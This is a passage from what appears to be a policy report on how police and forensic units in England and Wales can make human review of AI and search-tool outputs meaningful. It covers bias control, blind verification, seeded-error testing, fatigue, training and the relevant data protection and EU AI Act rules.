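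Police are now trying to get evidence from the upper part of the shoe as well. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Police STAR Fund Projects* includes a plan for a searchable database of uppers, with images taken in visible and infrared light. Infrared matters because some dark materials look pale to a night-vision camera. Gwinnett and Ingram (2024) report on this project in *When all is Tread and Done!* and note that little has been published on comparing footwear seen in CCTV. An examiner who gets a proposed match from such a database can't yet rely on published error rates, so she should describe the features that agree and avoid implying that the shoes are the same pair.

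Firearms examiners follow a sequence that suits the review of a ranked list. According to *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, they first check whether the marks are good enough to compare, then look at class characteristics, which many guns of the same type share, and finally at the individual marks that might distinguish one gun. They conclude that the items match or don't match, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

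Cartridge cases fired from the same model of pistol share many features, so a candidate may rank highly largely because of these class characteristics. The examiner should record class characteristics and individual marks separately, so that a second examiner can see whether the identification is based on more than the pistol's model.

### Phones and image collections

When examiners review a seized phone, the hard part is again finding what the software missed. Suppose a phone holds 50,000 images, 200 of them relevant to the case, and the software flags 1,000 images, including 160 of the relevant ones. An examiner who spends three seconds on each image can review the flagged ones in 50 minutes, while the whole phone would take her almost 42 hours. But if she reviews only the flagged images, she will miss the 40 relevant ones among the other 49,000.

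Random sampling won't help her much in finding a few items on one phone, although it works well for comparing error rates across many cases. If she checks 300 of the unflagged images, there is a 78% chance that she will see none of the 40. By the rule of three, even if she finds nothing relevant in the sample, she can't rule out 490 relevant images among the rest.

She will probably find more by searching where relevant images are likely to be. She could open everything taken within an hour of a flagged image, everything in the same folder and everything sent to the same contact. These searches take little time and don't depend on the software recognising what is in an image. Her report should list them and state how many images nobody viewed, so that the defence can suggest further searches.

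### Controlling what the examiner knows

Much of what police know about a suspect has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

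Stewart and Kukucka then tested the details that face search software often displays. They showed 149 members of the public an image of an offender and three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. In another, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the military.

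The scores affected how similar the faces seemed but not whom people chose. The criminal history did affect their choices. Of the people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with similar past crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the man with military service. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show that a criminal record always influences people more than a score. But Dror and Wertheim also found that scores affected fingerprint examiners less than position did. If a force can change only one thing on the screen at first, it should remove the criminal records.

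In the task with scores, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, as did 57% in the task with histories. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. An examiner who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, whereas a mistaken choice from an ordinary list may never be discovered.

Linear sequential unmasking is a method of revealing information in a fixed order and recording the examiner's judgement at each step. For a fingermark, it could work like this:

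1. A case manager removes names, criminal records and the investigators' theory of the crime.
2. The examiner studies the mark alone and records the features she can see.
3. She compares it with the candidate prints, without their scores or ranks, and records a conclusion for each one.
4. She sees the scores and ranks. She may change her mind, but the system keeps both answers and her reason for the change.

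The mark comes first because it is usually the poorer image. An examiner who starts with a clear reference print may look for its features in the mark and find some that aren't there. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint unit that shows its examiners the reference print only after they have analysed the mark. The unit also hides names and is considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list, though it wants more research first.

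Context can make an examiner's decision more accurate, since a man who has confessed is more likely to be the source of the print. But the court will already hear about the confession, so if it also influences the fingerprint result, the court counts it twice, and a false confession gains support from what looks like independent science. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes how small biases early in an investigation can "snowball" in this way. Examiners do need some details, such as the surface the mark came from or the age of a photograph, so the case manager should pass those on.

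An examiner may still abandon a correct answer at the last step, but the record lets a colleague or defence expert see what changed her mind.

### A second examiner

Blind verification is a second check by someone who doesn't know the first examiner's or the machine's answer. Its value depends on the two judgements being independent.

A tool proposes 1,000 matches, 900 true and 100 false. An examiner accepts 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. That gives 855 true matches and 20 false ones, so 2.3% of the 875 accepted matches are wrong. A second examiner with the same rates then checks those 875.

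| Second check | True matches left | False matches left | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Blind and fully independent | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Adopts the first answer half the time | 834 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Always adopts the first answer | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

The independent examiner rejects 80% of the remaining false matches. If she knows that a respected colleague has already accepted them, and goes along with him in half the cases, she rejects only 40%. If she always goes along with him, she rejects none, and her signature on the file doesn't make the result more reliable.

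Blind verification also rejects true matches. The first examiner rejected 45 of the 900, and the second rejects another 43. A third examiner could check the 59 matches on which the first two disagree. If she is as accurate as they are, she would restore about 41 true matches and about three false ones. Roughly 0.8% of the accepted matches would then be wrong. That seems worth 59 extra checks.

Two examiners can also make the same mistake independently, because some pairs of prints are deceptive. In the 2025 study of FBI searches, nobody repeated another examiner's false identification. This is encouraging, but one person made most of those errors and may have been unusual. By contrast, 15% of the wrongful exclusions recurred with a different examiner. That is well above the 4.2% of true pairs that examiners wrongly excluded overall, so certain pairs probably misled several people. A second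 check may therefore remove more false identifications than wrongful exclusions.

The example's error rates are invented. They are closer to the results for untrained people comparing faces than to those for fingerprint examiners, who accepted far fewer than 20% of non-matching pairs in that study. A unit should run the calculation with its own figures before deciding how many checks to pay for.

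### When examiners are scarce

The main objection to blind verification is that it takes time that units with backlogs don't have. If each check takes half an hour, rechecking all 875 accepted matches would take about 438 hours. Investigators would wait longer for results, and an offender might remain free in the meantime.

A unit can answer much of this objection by reserving blind checks for difficult or decisive matches. Suppose 200 of the 875 matches are difficult or decisive, and these include 16 of the 20 false matches. Checking those 200 would take 100 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to check all 875, and would remove about 13 false matches instead of 16.

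This depends on choosing the right 200. Good criteria would be a poor-quality mark, a second candidate that looks almost as good, or little other evidence in the case. A match that could put someone in custody should also qualify, even if it looks easy. The first examiner's confidence alone is a poor guide, just as a tool's is. As with any triage, the unit should also check a few of the rest at random.

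If the second examiner's queue contains only accepted matches, she can guess the first examiner's answer. Mixing in some rejected matches prevents this and can recover true matches that the first examiner missed. In the example, the first examiner rejected 125 proposed matches, of which 45 were true. If the unit adds a random 50 of the 125 to the queue, the second examiner should see about 18 true matches and accept 17 of them. This adds 25 hours of work.

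In a small laboratory, the second examiner may recognise a case that her colleague discussed over lunch, so neighbouring forces could exchange difficult comparisons, provided that they remove the case details before sending the images. A detective who urgently needs a lead can use a single examiner's result before the second check, if the report states that nobody has verified it and the force waits for that check before making an arrest that depends on the result.

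### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for much of this work. The current version of its statutory code, published as *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. Among other quality requirements, the code says forensic units must use valid methods, test people's competence when they start and throughout their time in the job, document their procedures and carry out internal audits. Leaders must provide enough resources. For many activities, units must also hold accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body.

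The code defines the activities it covers, and it applies to a police officer who carries one out even if her job is not described as forensic. When a unit uses an AI tool for a covered activity, the tool is part of the unit's method, and the unit has to be able to show that the method is valid.

| Covered by the code | Not yet covered |
|---|---|
| Comparing fingerprints | Speech and audio analysis |
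| Coding, screening and comparing footwear marks | Analysis of communications network data |
| Classifying firearms and ballistics | Case review |
| Capturing and analysing data from digital devices | Managing a forensic database service |
| Recovering CCTV and specialist video analysis | |

The code may therefore not cover software that compares voices, but it probably covers software that sorts the images on a phone. Its summary list has no separate entry for comparing faces, so a force should check whether its face searches count as specialist video analysis. The code also allows alternatives to full compliance for limited kinds of footwear coding, CCTV recovery and audio processing.

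Validating a method means showing that it is fit for its specific purpose. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers* states that units should validate all routine methods before using them on live cases, for intelligence as well as evidence. A force therefore can't avoid testing a face search tool by calling its results "intelligence only".

Gary Pugh, the Regulator, has asked whether AI in forensic science can be validated and whether practitioners are in control of it. In *Using AI in forensic science*, Pugh (2024) also asked whether expert opinion is becoming the product of people and AI together, or of AI alone. A laboratory can validate a search tool with a fixed task by running it on marks or faces whose true source is known. A tool that the supplier keeps updating is harder to validate, because a test of one version may not apply to the next.

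The test should include the examiner as well as the software, because a supplier's accuracy figure covers only the software. White and colleagues estimated that human errors could halve a face search system's benchmark accuracy. A unit should give its own staff realistic candidate lists, some without the right person, and measure false matches and misses separately. It should repeat the test after a software update or a change to the screen.

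Experience with the software is also not enough to make an examiner competent, given that long-serving passport staff did no better than beginners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US audit in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. However, training has small and inconsistent benefits for face matching, so a unit should choose examiners partly by their test scores.

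The Regulator can investigate a unit and order it to comply if its work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial. But failing to meet the code doesn't automatically keep evidence out of court. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, tells prosecutors not to reject evidence for that reason alone and to judge each case separately. The issue will often be how much weight the evidence deserves. If a unit can't produce test results for its search tool, that weight will depend largely on the examiner's own comparison, including the notes she made before she saw the software's answer.

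## Training reviewers and measuring whether they find errors

Unlike fingerprint examiners, reviewers in licensing and intelligence rarely have test material with known answers, so they mostly learn on live cases. They need practice at finding errors, and their managers need a way to tell whether the practice worked.

### What reviewers need to practise

Reviewers need to know how the particular tool they are checking goes wrong, for example by dropping the last pages of long files. General AI awareness courses teach that AI can be wrong, but that is true of every tool, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which line of a summary to look up first. In the recruitment experiment described earlier, information about how the tool goes wrong worked better than a reminder of responsibility.

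The reviewer also has to trace a claim to the first record of it, because a link alone is weak evidence that the claim is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an output was accurate. A good exercise would therefore include a few links to genuine documents that don't support the sentences citing them.

A reviewer has to recognise when her check is too limited to count as a review. If the interview recording is missing and she has compared a summary only with an AI transcript, she should write that down instead of ticking "reviewed".

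Refusing to sign off is harder to teach, because the usual obstacle is a supervisor who wants to clear a backlog. A unit could practise all of this in half a day, using a closed file, a summary containing four errors, a missing recording and a supervisor who wants the case finished by noon. Real supervisors should take part, since they will have to accept the refusals.

### What police training offers

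The national course on Microsoft Copilot takes about ten minutes, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). Its motto is "Use. Check. Own." It covers what Copilot can do, warns that outputs may be inaccurate, incomplete, outdated or biased, and makes users accountable for what they generate. Users learn to consider the source, sense and impact of any content before relying on it, and not to use Copilot on evidential material without specific approval.

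That is a reasonable start for someone drafting an email. An officer who followed the "source" part would have looked up the West Ham fixture. But ten minutes is half as long as one proper check takes in the earlier staffing example, and the College's description doesn't mention practice on faulty outputs or a test of whether people find the faults.

BASC reports that the College of Policing has introduced a mandatory course for firearms enquiry officers, who visit and interview applicants, and that the Home Office has withdrawn funding for training. The College's *Responsibilities* (2014), which it updated in 2024 while developing national training, sets out the skills the job requires. Officers should probe sensitive subjects, question their own assumptions and notice clues such as debt or drunken incidents. Neither this guidance nor BASC's account of the course mentions AI. These skills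 would help an officer reading an AI summary only if she knows that it may have left out such clues.

The College also offers an introductory intelligence course for everyone in policing who deals with the public, and advanced training for specialists, according to its page *Build intelligence skills for better policing*. An analyst needs that grounding to notice when a summary omits a source grade. A force would probably still have to add practice on AI summaries. PoliceAI will provide more national training, according to the NPCC's *New GBP 115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals*. Ogbonna and colleagues want PoliceAI to specify which skills officers must have before they may use LLM tools. A sensible requirement would be to show in a test that they can find errors.

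### Fictional threats at airports

A seeded error is an error placed in the work on purpose to test whether reviewers find it. Airports have the most experience with this idea, through a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, a message shows whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image, in case it contains a real threat. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if she misses a fake. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the image library approved for UK machines.

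The fakes make threats less rare, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect, and they show how many threats each screener finds.

It was unclear for a long time whether those scores reflected how well screeners find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fakes were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study had found a modest link in one dataset and none in another, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

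Buser and colleagues also worked out how many fakes a fair score requires. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with luck making up the rest. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, provided that the fakes were hard enough for people to miss more than a tenth of them. A longer test is more reliable, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

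new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a test with 100 fakes per screener has a reliability of 0.7, it needs about 170 per screener to reach 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

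### Seeding errors in police work

A police unit could adapt the method in five steps.

1. Choose errors that the tool has actually made, or close copies of them, and include omissions. Two people who know the work should agree that each error is material and that the source reveals it.
2. Insert each error into a copy of an output from a closed case, with its source records attached, and put the copy in the reviewer's queue. Add some copies with no error.
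3. Record whether she finds the error, and whether she objects to anything that was right. If she rejects the output for some other reason, that isn't a hit.
4. Tell her the result as soon as she finishes, and show her the passage in the source.
5. Remove the copy from the system she works in, and confirm that nobody has sent or saved it elsewhere.

To seed an error, a licensing unit could omit an entry about a withdrawn complaint of domestic abuse, an intelligence unit could change "realistic possibility" to "likely", and a forensic unit could leave the true match out of a candidate list.

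If two people spent 15 minutes preparing and agreeing each error, a library of 200 would take each of them 50 hours. Forces could share the work. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI set up shared collections of anonymised or synthetic material for testing tools, and the same collections could supply errors for testing people. A police library would also need to replace its errors before staff learned the answers. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its fakes every year.

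A reasonable objection to seeded errors is that they may contaminate police records. If an invented conviction got into a live file, it would be the kind of error the check is meant to stop, and the more realistic it was, the less likely anyone would be to notice it. Software safeguards sometimes fail; EFF, a digital rights group, reports that a bug in one American report-writing tool let officers bypass its review safeguards on at least three occasions.

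For this reason, the unit should plant test errors in copies of closed cases. Airports have to test screeners with fake items during live screening, while passengers wait, but police have years of finished files to use. The unit should change the names and dates in both the output and its sources, so that reviewers don't recognise the case and no false information is attached to a real person. It should keep the copies in a separate store that can't export to case files. If a force ever plants an error in a live output, the software should restore the original and make the reviewer check it again, as airport screeners do.

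### Draft One and the flying squirrel

Draft One, the tool with that bug, is made by the American company Axon and writes police reports from body-worn camera audio. Officers must review each report, fill in the blanks and sign off its accuracy, according to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*. Agencies can also set the tool to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. If an officer submits a report with one of these sentences still in it, the agency can tell that the officer hasn't read it.

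Axon's *Draft One User Guide* explains that each agency's administrators configure the safeguards, so an agency can leave this safeguard off. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "we're generally getting not-great feedback" about it. There seems to be no public count of agencies that use it, but the remark suggests it isn't popular. Some agencies rely on the sign-off. The Boulder Police Department, for example, acknowledges that Draft One narratives can contain mistakes and points to officers' review as the safeguard.

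The squirrel sentence is a fair test of whether an officer read the page, and it is safer than a realistic error because a prosecutor would probably spot it if the officer missed it. But it can't show whether the officer compared the draft with the recording. Looking for squirrels would not have exposed the invented description in the Hertfordshire witness statement. An officer used to looking for absurd sentences may even think she has finished her review once she has deleted one.

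Airports have a milder version of this problem, because some projected threat images look fake. A bomb, for example, may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 projected threat images mixed with many harmless ones. About one in six of the projected images had a flaw of this kind. The odd angles made threats easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without these flaws, instead of 11.7%.

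Police can't assume that planting errors in written material would work as well, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught far more typing mistakes than errors that required knowledge of the rules. A test that planted only wrong dates would teach staff to check dates. The best protection is to plant errors that reviewers have missed in the past and that were found later, and to report the results separately for each kind of error.

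### How little a small test shows

Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 seeded errors. Her detection rate is 80%, but with so few errors she may have been lucky or unlucky. A standard way of calculating the range, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
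|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Two reviewers who each find 70% of errors in the long run would differ by four or more on a 20-error test over a fifth of the time. If one reviewer finds 16 errors and another finds 12, a manager may therefore be wrong to conclude that the second is the weaker reviewer.

Larger tests take months. Giving each reviewer in the earlier example one seeded output a day would use one of her 18 daily checks and produce 20 results in four working weeks, 100 in five months and 170 in about eight months. The reviewers' combined results would accumulate three times as fast, so reliable results for the unit would come before those for individual reviewers.

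Given those figures, seeded errors would be traps, as some people complain, if a manager disciplined someone for scoring 12 out of 20, because the low score would often be due to bad luck. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold, but the screeners at least know they are being monitored and get immediate feedback. A police force should tell staff roughly how often seeded errors will appear, and use individual results only for coaching until there are enough to justify more serious action.

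Seeded errors can also help reviewers. If all three reviewers miss the same omission, the cause is probably the layout or the time allowed, and they have evidence to take to their manager. Feedback may make the job more bearable too, since the university tutors in Faas and colleagues' study complained about the lack of it.

### Why acceptance, overrides and time saved mislead

Most forces will find it easier to count what the software already logs. In this invented example, three reviewers each check 100 outputs, ten of which contain a material error.

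| Reviewer | Outputs rejected | Errors found, out of 10 | Sound outputs rejected, out of 90 | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Beth | 10 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Asha and Beth have the same override and acceptance rates, but Asha finds nine errors and Beth finds two. Carl saves the most time, and nobody complains about his rejections because they are always right. He looks like the best reviewer in the unit on a dashboard that shows only speed and disputed decisions, even though he misses seven in ten errors.

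Vendors sell these tools mainly on the time they save. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) notes that vendors including Axon have claimed reductions of 80% to 90% in the time officers spend on reports. A 90% cut would leave three minutes for a report that used to take 30, which is too little time to replay a ten-minute encounter. EFF reports that agencies' results for Draft One are mixed, with some finding no real saving. Ogbonna and colleagues point out that the lack of savings could be a good sign, because the officers may be using the time to think.

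Counting corrections is better, but it requires the first draft. EFF found that Draft One was designed not to keep first drafts, and that its logs recorded little more than when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, so a police chief could not tell from them whether officers corrected anything. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a newer analysis that compares drafts with the reports officers submit. This would identify an officer who never changes a word, but not one who corrects the grammar and leaves a false sentence in place.

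Even the detection rate can mislead if all errors count equally. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they could do. Suppose that 16 of the 20 seeded errors are moderately serious, such as a wrong date, and count for one point each, while the other four are omitted threats and count for ten each. A reviewer who finds all 16 moderate errors and none of the omitted threats scores 80% unweighted and 29% weighted. Another who finds 12 moderate errors and all four omitted threats also scores 80% unweighted, but 93% weighted. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the force should fix them before the test.

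A more informative set of measures would combine the weighted detection rate, the share of sound outputs that reviewers reject, and the errors that a second person finds in a random sample of signed-off outputs. Checking time and queue length help explain the results. If reviewers find nearly all the seeded errors but the second person keeps finding others, the seeded ones are too easy to spot. If detection drops whenever the queue grows, the unit needs more staff or fewer outputs rather than more training.

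A force can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers log 40 real errors in a month and find 80% of the seeded ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about ten. But if the 80% comes from a test with only 20 seeded errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about four to nearly 30. The estimate will also be too low if real errors are harder to find than seeded ones.

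### Breaks and rotation

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage at airports should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

The 20-minute limit seems to come from laboratory vigilance research like Mackworth's, and studies of baggage screening only partly support it. In a simulated task, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline in performance over an hour, with or without breaks, although breaks made people less distressed. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) then reported a four-month trial at a working airport. The 22 screeners who could continue for up to 60 minutes found 85.5% of the fake threats, and the 19 who kept to about 20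 minutes found 85.7%. In the long sessions, detection fell over time only when bags were coming through quickly. However, the screeners in those sessions could stop when they felt tired, and they averaged 35 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of making someone work the full hour.

Speed also mattered in an earlier airport study. Buser and colleagues report that when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 minutes.

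A forensic examiner checking 1,000 flagged phone images is doing work much like a baggage screener's. At 20 images a minute, the check takes her 50 minutes, so she should take at least one break during it, even if photographs are easier to read than X-rays. An officer who spends 20 minutes comparing one summary with a file is doing a very different job, and there is no good reason to make her take a break after each one.

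Reviewers' surroundings may also affect how many errors they find. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,482 screeners' results at the checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. In the quiet room they missed about 9% fewer of the fake threats, though they took a little longer over the ones they missed. The researchers can't be sure that noise and impatient passengers caused the difference, but a licensing unit could easily test the idea by taking reviewers off the phones for two hours.

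These effects were all small compared with the differences between individual screeners. Latscha and colleagues conclude that choosing and training people well would improve detection more than moving them to another room. A force with a limited budget should probably also put selection and training ahead of changes to break schedules.

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Screeners already rotate between the X-ray machine and jobs such as searching bags, but these studies didn't compare them with screeners who stayed at the machine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, along with training staff to recognise their own fatigue. In a licensing unit, reviewers could alternate reviews with home visits, which would also let them meet applicants in person.

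### Regular work without the tool

Reviewers learn what a good summary looks like by writing summaries. If a tool writes them all, that knowledge fades, and new recruits may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also cite recent studies from other fields that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and more difficulty spotting abnormalities. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly police staff lose the skill.

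Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that officers periodically complete tasks without the LLM. Participants in their workshop also worried about what would happen when the system broke down and nobody remembered how to work without it. No tested figure shows how often officers should practise. Writing one summary a week without the LLM would be a modest start. If that takes an hour, each reviewer would do three fewer of her 90 weekly checks.

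The unit can make more use of that hour by running the tool on the same file afterwards and comparing the two summaries. The reviewer may learn that she left something out. If the tool left something out, an ordinary check might have missed it, and the unit can add this realistic error to its library. New staff should do more of this work, and should be able to write a sound summary before they sign off the tool's.

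## Legal duties and governance of the review process

In England and Wales, the legal test is whether a person played a meaningful part in a decision. Each police force has to work out for itself how much time, skill and staff that takes. The law does not require forces to measure how many errors their reviewers find.

### Meaningful human involvement

Police handle personal data under two sets of rules. Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers law enforcement work such as preventing and investigating crime. The UK GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers most of a force's other work, such as managing staff. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in both, with effect from 5 February 2026.

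A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the force normally has to tell them about it, let them comment on and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. These duties do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start. A force that mistakes a token check for a real one may therefore deny people these protections as well as a proper review.

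Neither set of rules defines "meaningful". Anyone applying the term must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The Secretary of State can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained in *Meaningful human involvement* that, to meet the test, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO was the data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

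That document is about recruitment, but one of its examples closely resembles police triage. A hiring manager is trained to review every candidate's score, but she reads the "green" candidates' answers and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A licensing unit that studies its complex renewals and clicks through the "low risk" ones could have the same problem, because careful review of some cases doesn't make human involvement in the others meaningful. The ICO also found that employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from over-relying on scores when there were many applications.

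In March 2026 the regulator published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new rules. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, reviewers would need training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and occasional spot checks would not be enough. The draft covers only the UK GDPR and refers police to separate guidance for law enforcement work. The consultation closed in May, but in mid-November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

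An older ICO post gives more practical guidance on reviewers' authority. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Organisations should also flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs. This evidence matters because a reviewer who agrees with a good tool 98% of the time may be doing the job well.

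### Which rules cover firearms licensing

Firearms licensing could fall under either the UK GDPR or Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, and neither set of rules on automated decisions mentions it. Part 3 covers preventing threats to public security, and licensing officers mainly consider public safety. However, police don't suspect most applicants of anything, and granting a certificate is closer to ordinary public administration than to an investigation. The UK GDPR therefore seems the better fit for routine grants and renewals, while Part 3 is more likely to apply once police are investigating a holder for an offence. This is a matter of interpretation, so a force's data protection officer should settle it in writing before the force buys a tool.

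| | UK GDPR | Part 3 (law enforcement) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing decisions likely to count as significant | Grants and refusals | Refusals and revocations, because the effect must be adverse |
| Solely automated decisions that use health data | Allowed with explicit consent, or for a substantial public interest if the law requires or authorises the decision | Allowed with explicit consent, or if the law requires or authorises the decision |
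| Withholding the safeguards | These articles contain no exemption | Allowed for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person is meaningfully involved in promptly reconsidering the decision |

The treatment of grants matters most. If software renewed a man's shotgun certificate without anyone reading his file, Part 3's safeguards would not apply, because the decision was in his favour. The UK GDPR's safeguards would apply, but only he could use them to contest the renewal. A partner who is afraid of him could not. A unit can therefore comply with data protection law and still leave a gun with a dangerous person. It should follow the stricter rule on each point and have a person decide every grant.

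### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act specifies in more detail what a reviewer needs. It doesn't govern how police in England and Wales use AI, but suppliers that also sell in the EU will have to design their systems to comply with it.

Article 14 is mainly about the design of high-risk systems, which include many police tools. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

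Article 14 sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as putting a name to a face on CCTV. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate, so the police may be exempt even though the rule seems aimed at them. The word "separately" also doesn't clearly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer, and a second examiner who follows a colleague won't catch that colleague's errors.

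These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including police tools. The Act's current text will show whether that date was adopted.

### What the rules leave open

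Police guidance comes closest to dealing with workload. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* tells forces to count the human in the loop among a project's costs, and to consider whether they have the capacity to act on the extra assessments if they buy a fast risk assessment tool. Under the College's *Deciding when to use AI*, a person who knows the tool's risks and limitations makes the final decision.

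| Source | Time for a check | Competence | Authority | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK rules on automated decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ICO explanations and draft guidance | Must come before the decision takes effect; no minimum length | Required | Required | High volume is a known risk; no limit |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum length | Required | Required | "Necessary support" only |
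| College of Policing guidance | No minimum length | Officers need to know how the tool works | A person makes the decision | Forces should check their capacity; no limit |

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services, says that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". That standard does not set how many cases one person can review in a day. A single limit would be hard to put in legislation, because a proper check may take two minutes for one tool and an hour for another. Someone therefore has to set a limit for each tool, or the size of the queue will determine how long each check lasts.

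### Who decides inside a force

Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight has to be deliberate, with specific people assigned and trained to do it. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of a tool's performance over many cases, and from checks that the organisation follows the rules. A reviewer can correct a bad summary, but she can't tell from individual cases that the tool has started dropping the last page of every long file. The table shows one way a force could divide the work.

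| Person | What they decide | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Chief officer | Whether to use the tool, for which decisions, and how much risk to accept | Deploying it without enough reviewers |
| Tool owner, a named senior member of staff | Whether test results support each use, and when to suspend the tool | Keeping it running after it passes a limit |
| Unit manager | Who reviews, and how many outputs the unit accepts each day | Accepting more than the unit can check |
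| Reviewer | Whether to accept, correct or reject an output | Skipping a check that she had the time and sources to do |
| Supplier | How the product works, within the contract | Concealing known faults, or changing the tool without notice |

The tool owner should not be the manager whose backlog the tool is meant to clear. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from the AIPAS project, includes a principle of impartiality, under which people who hold an AI system to account should, where practicable, be independent of the managers who buy and deploy it. A small force could appoint a tool owner from a neighbouring force.

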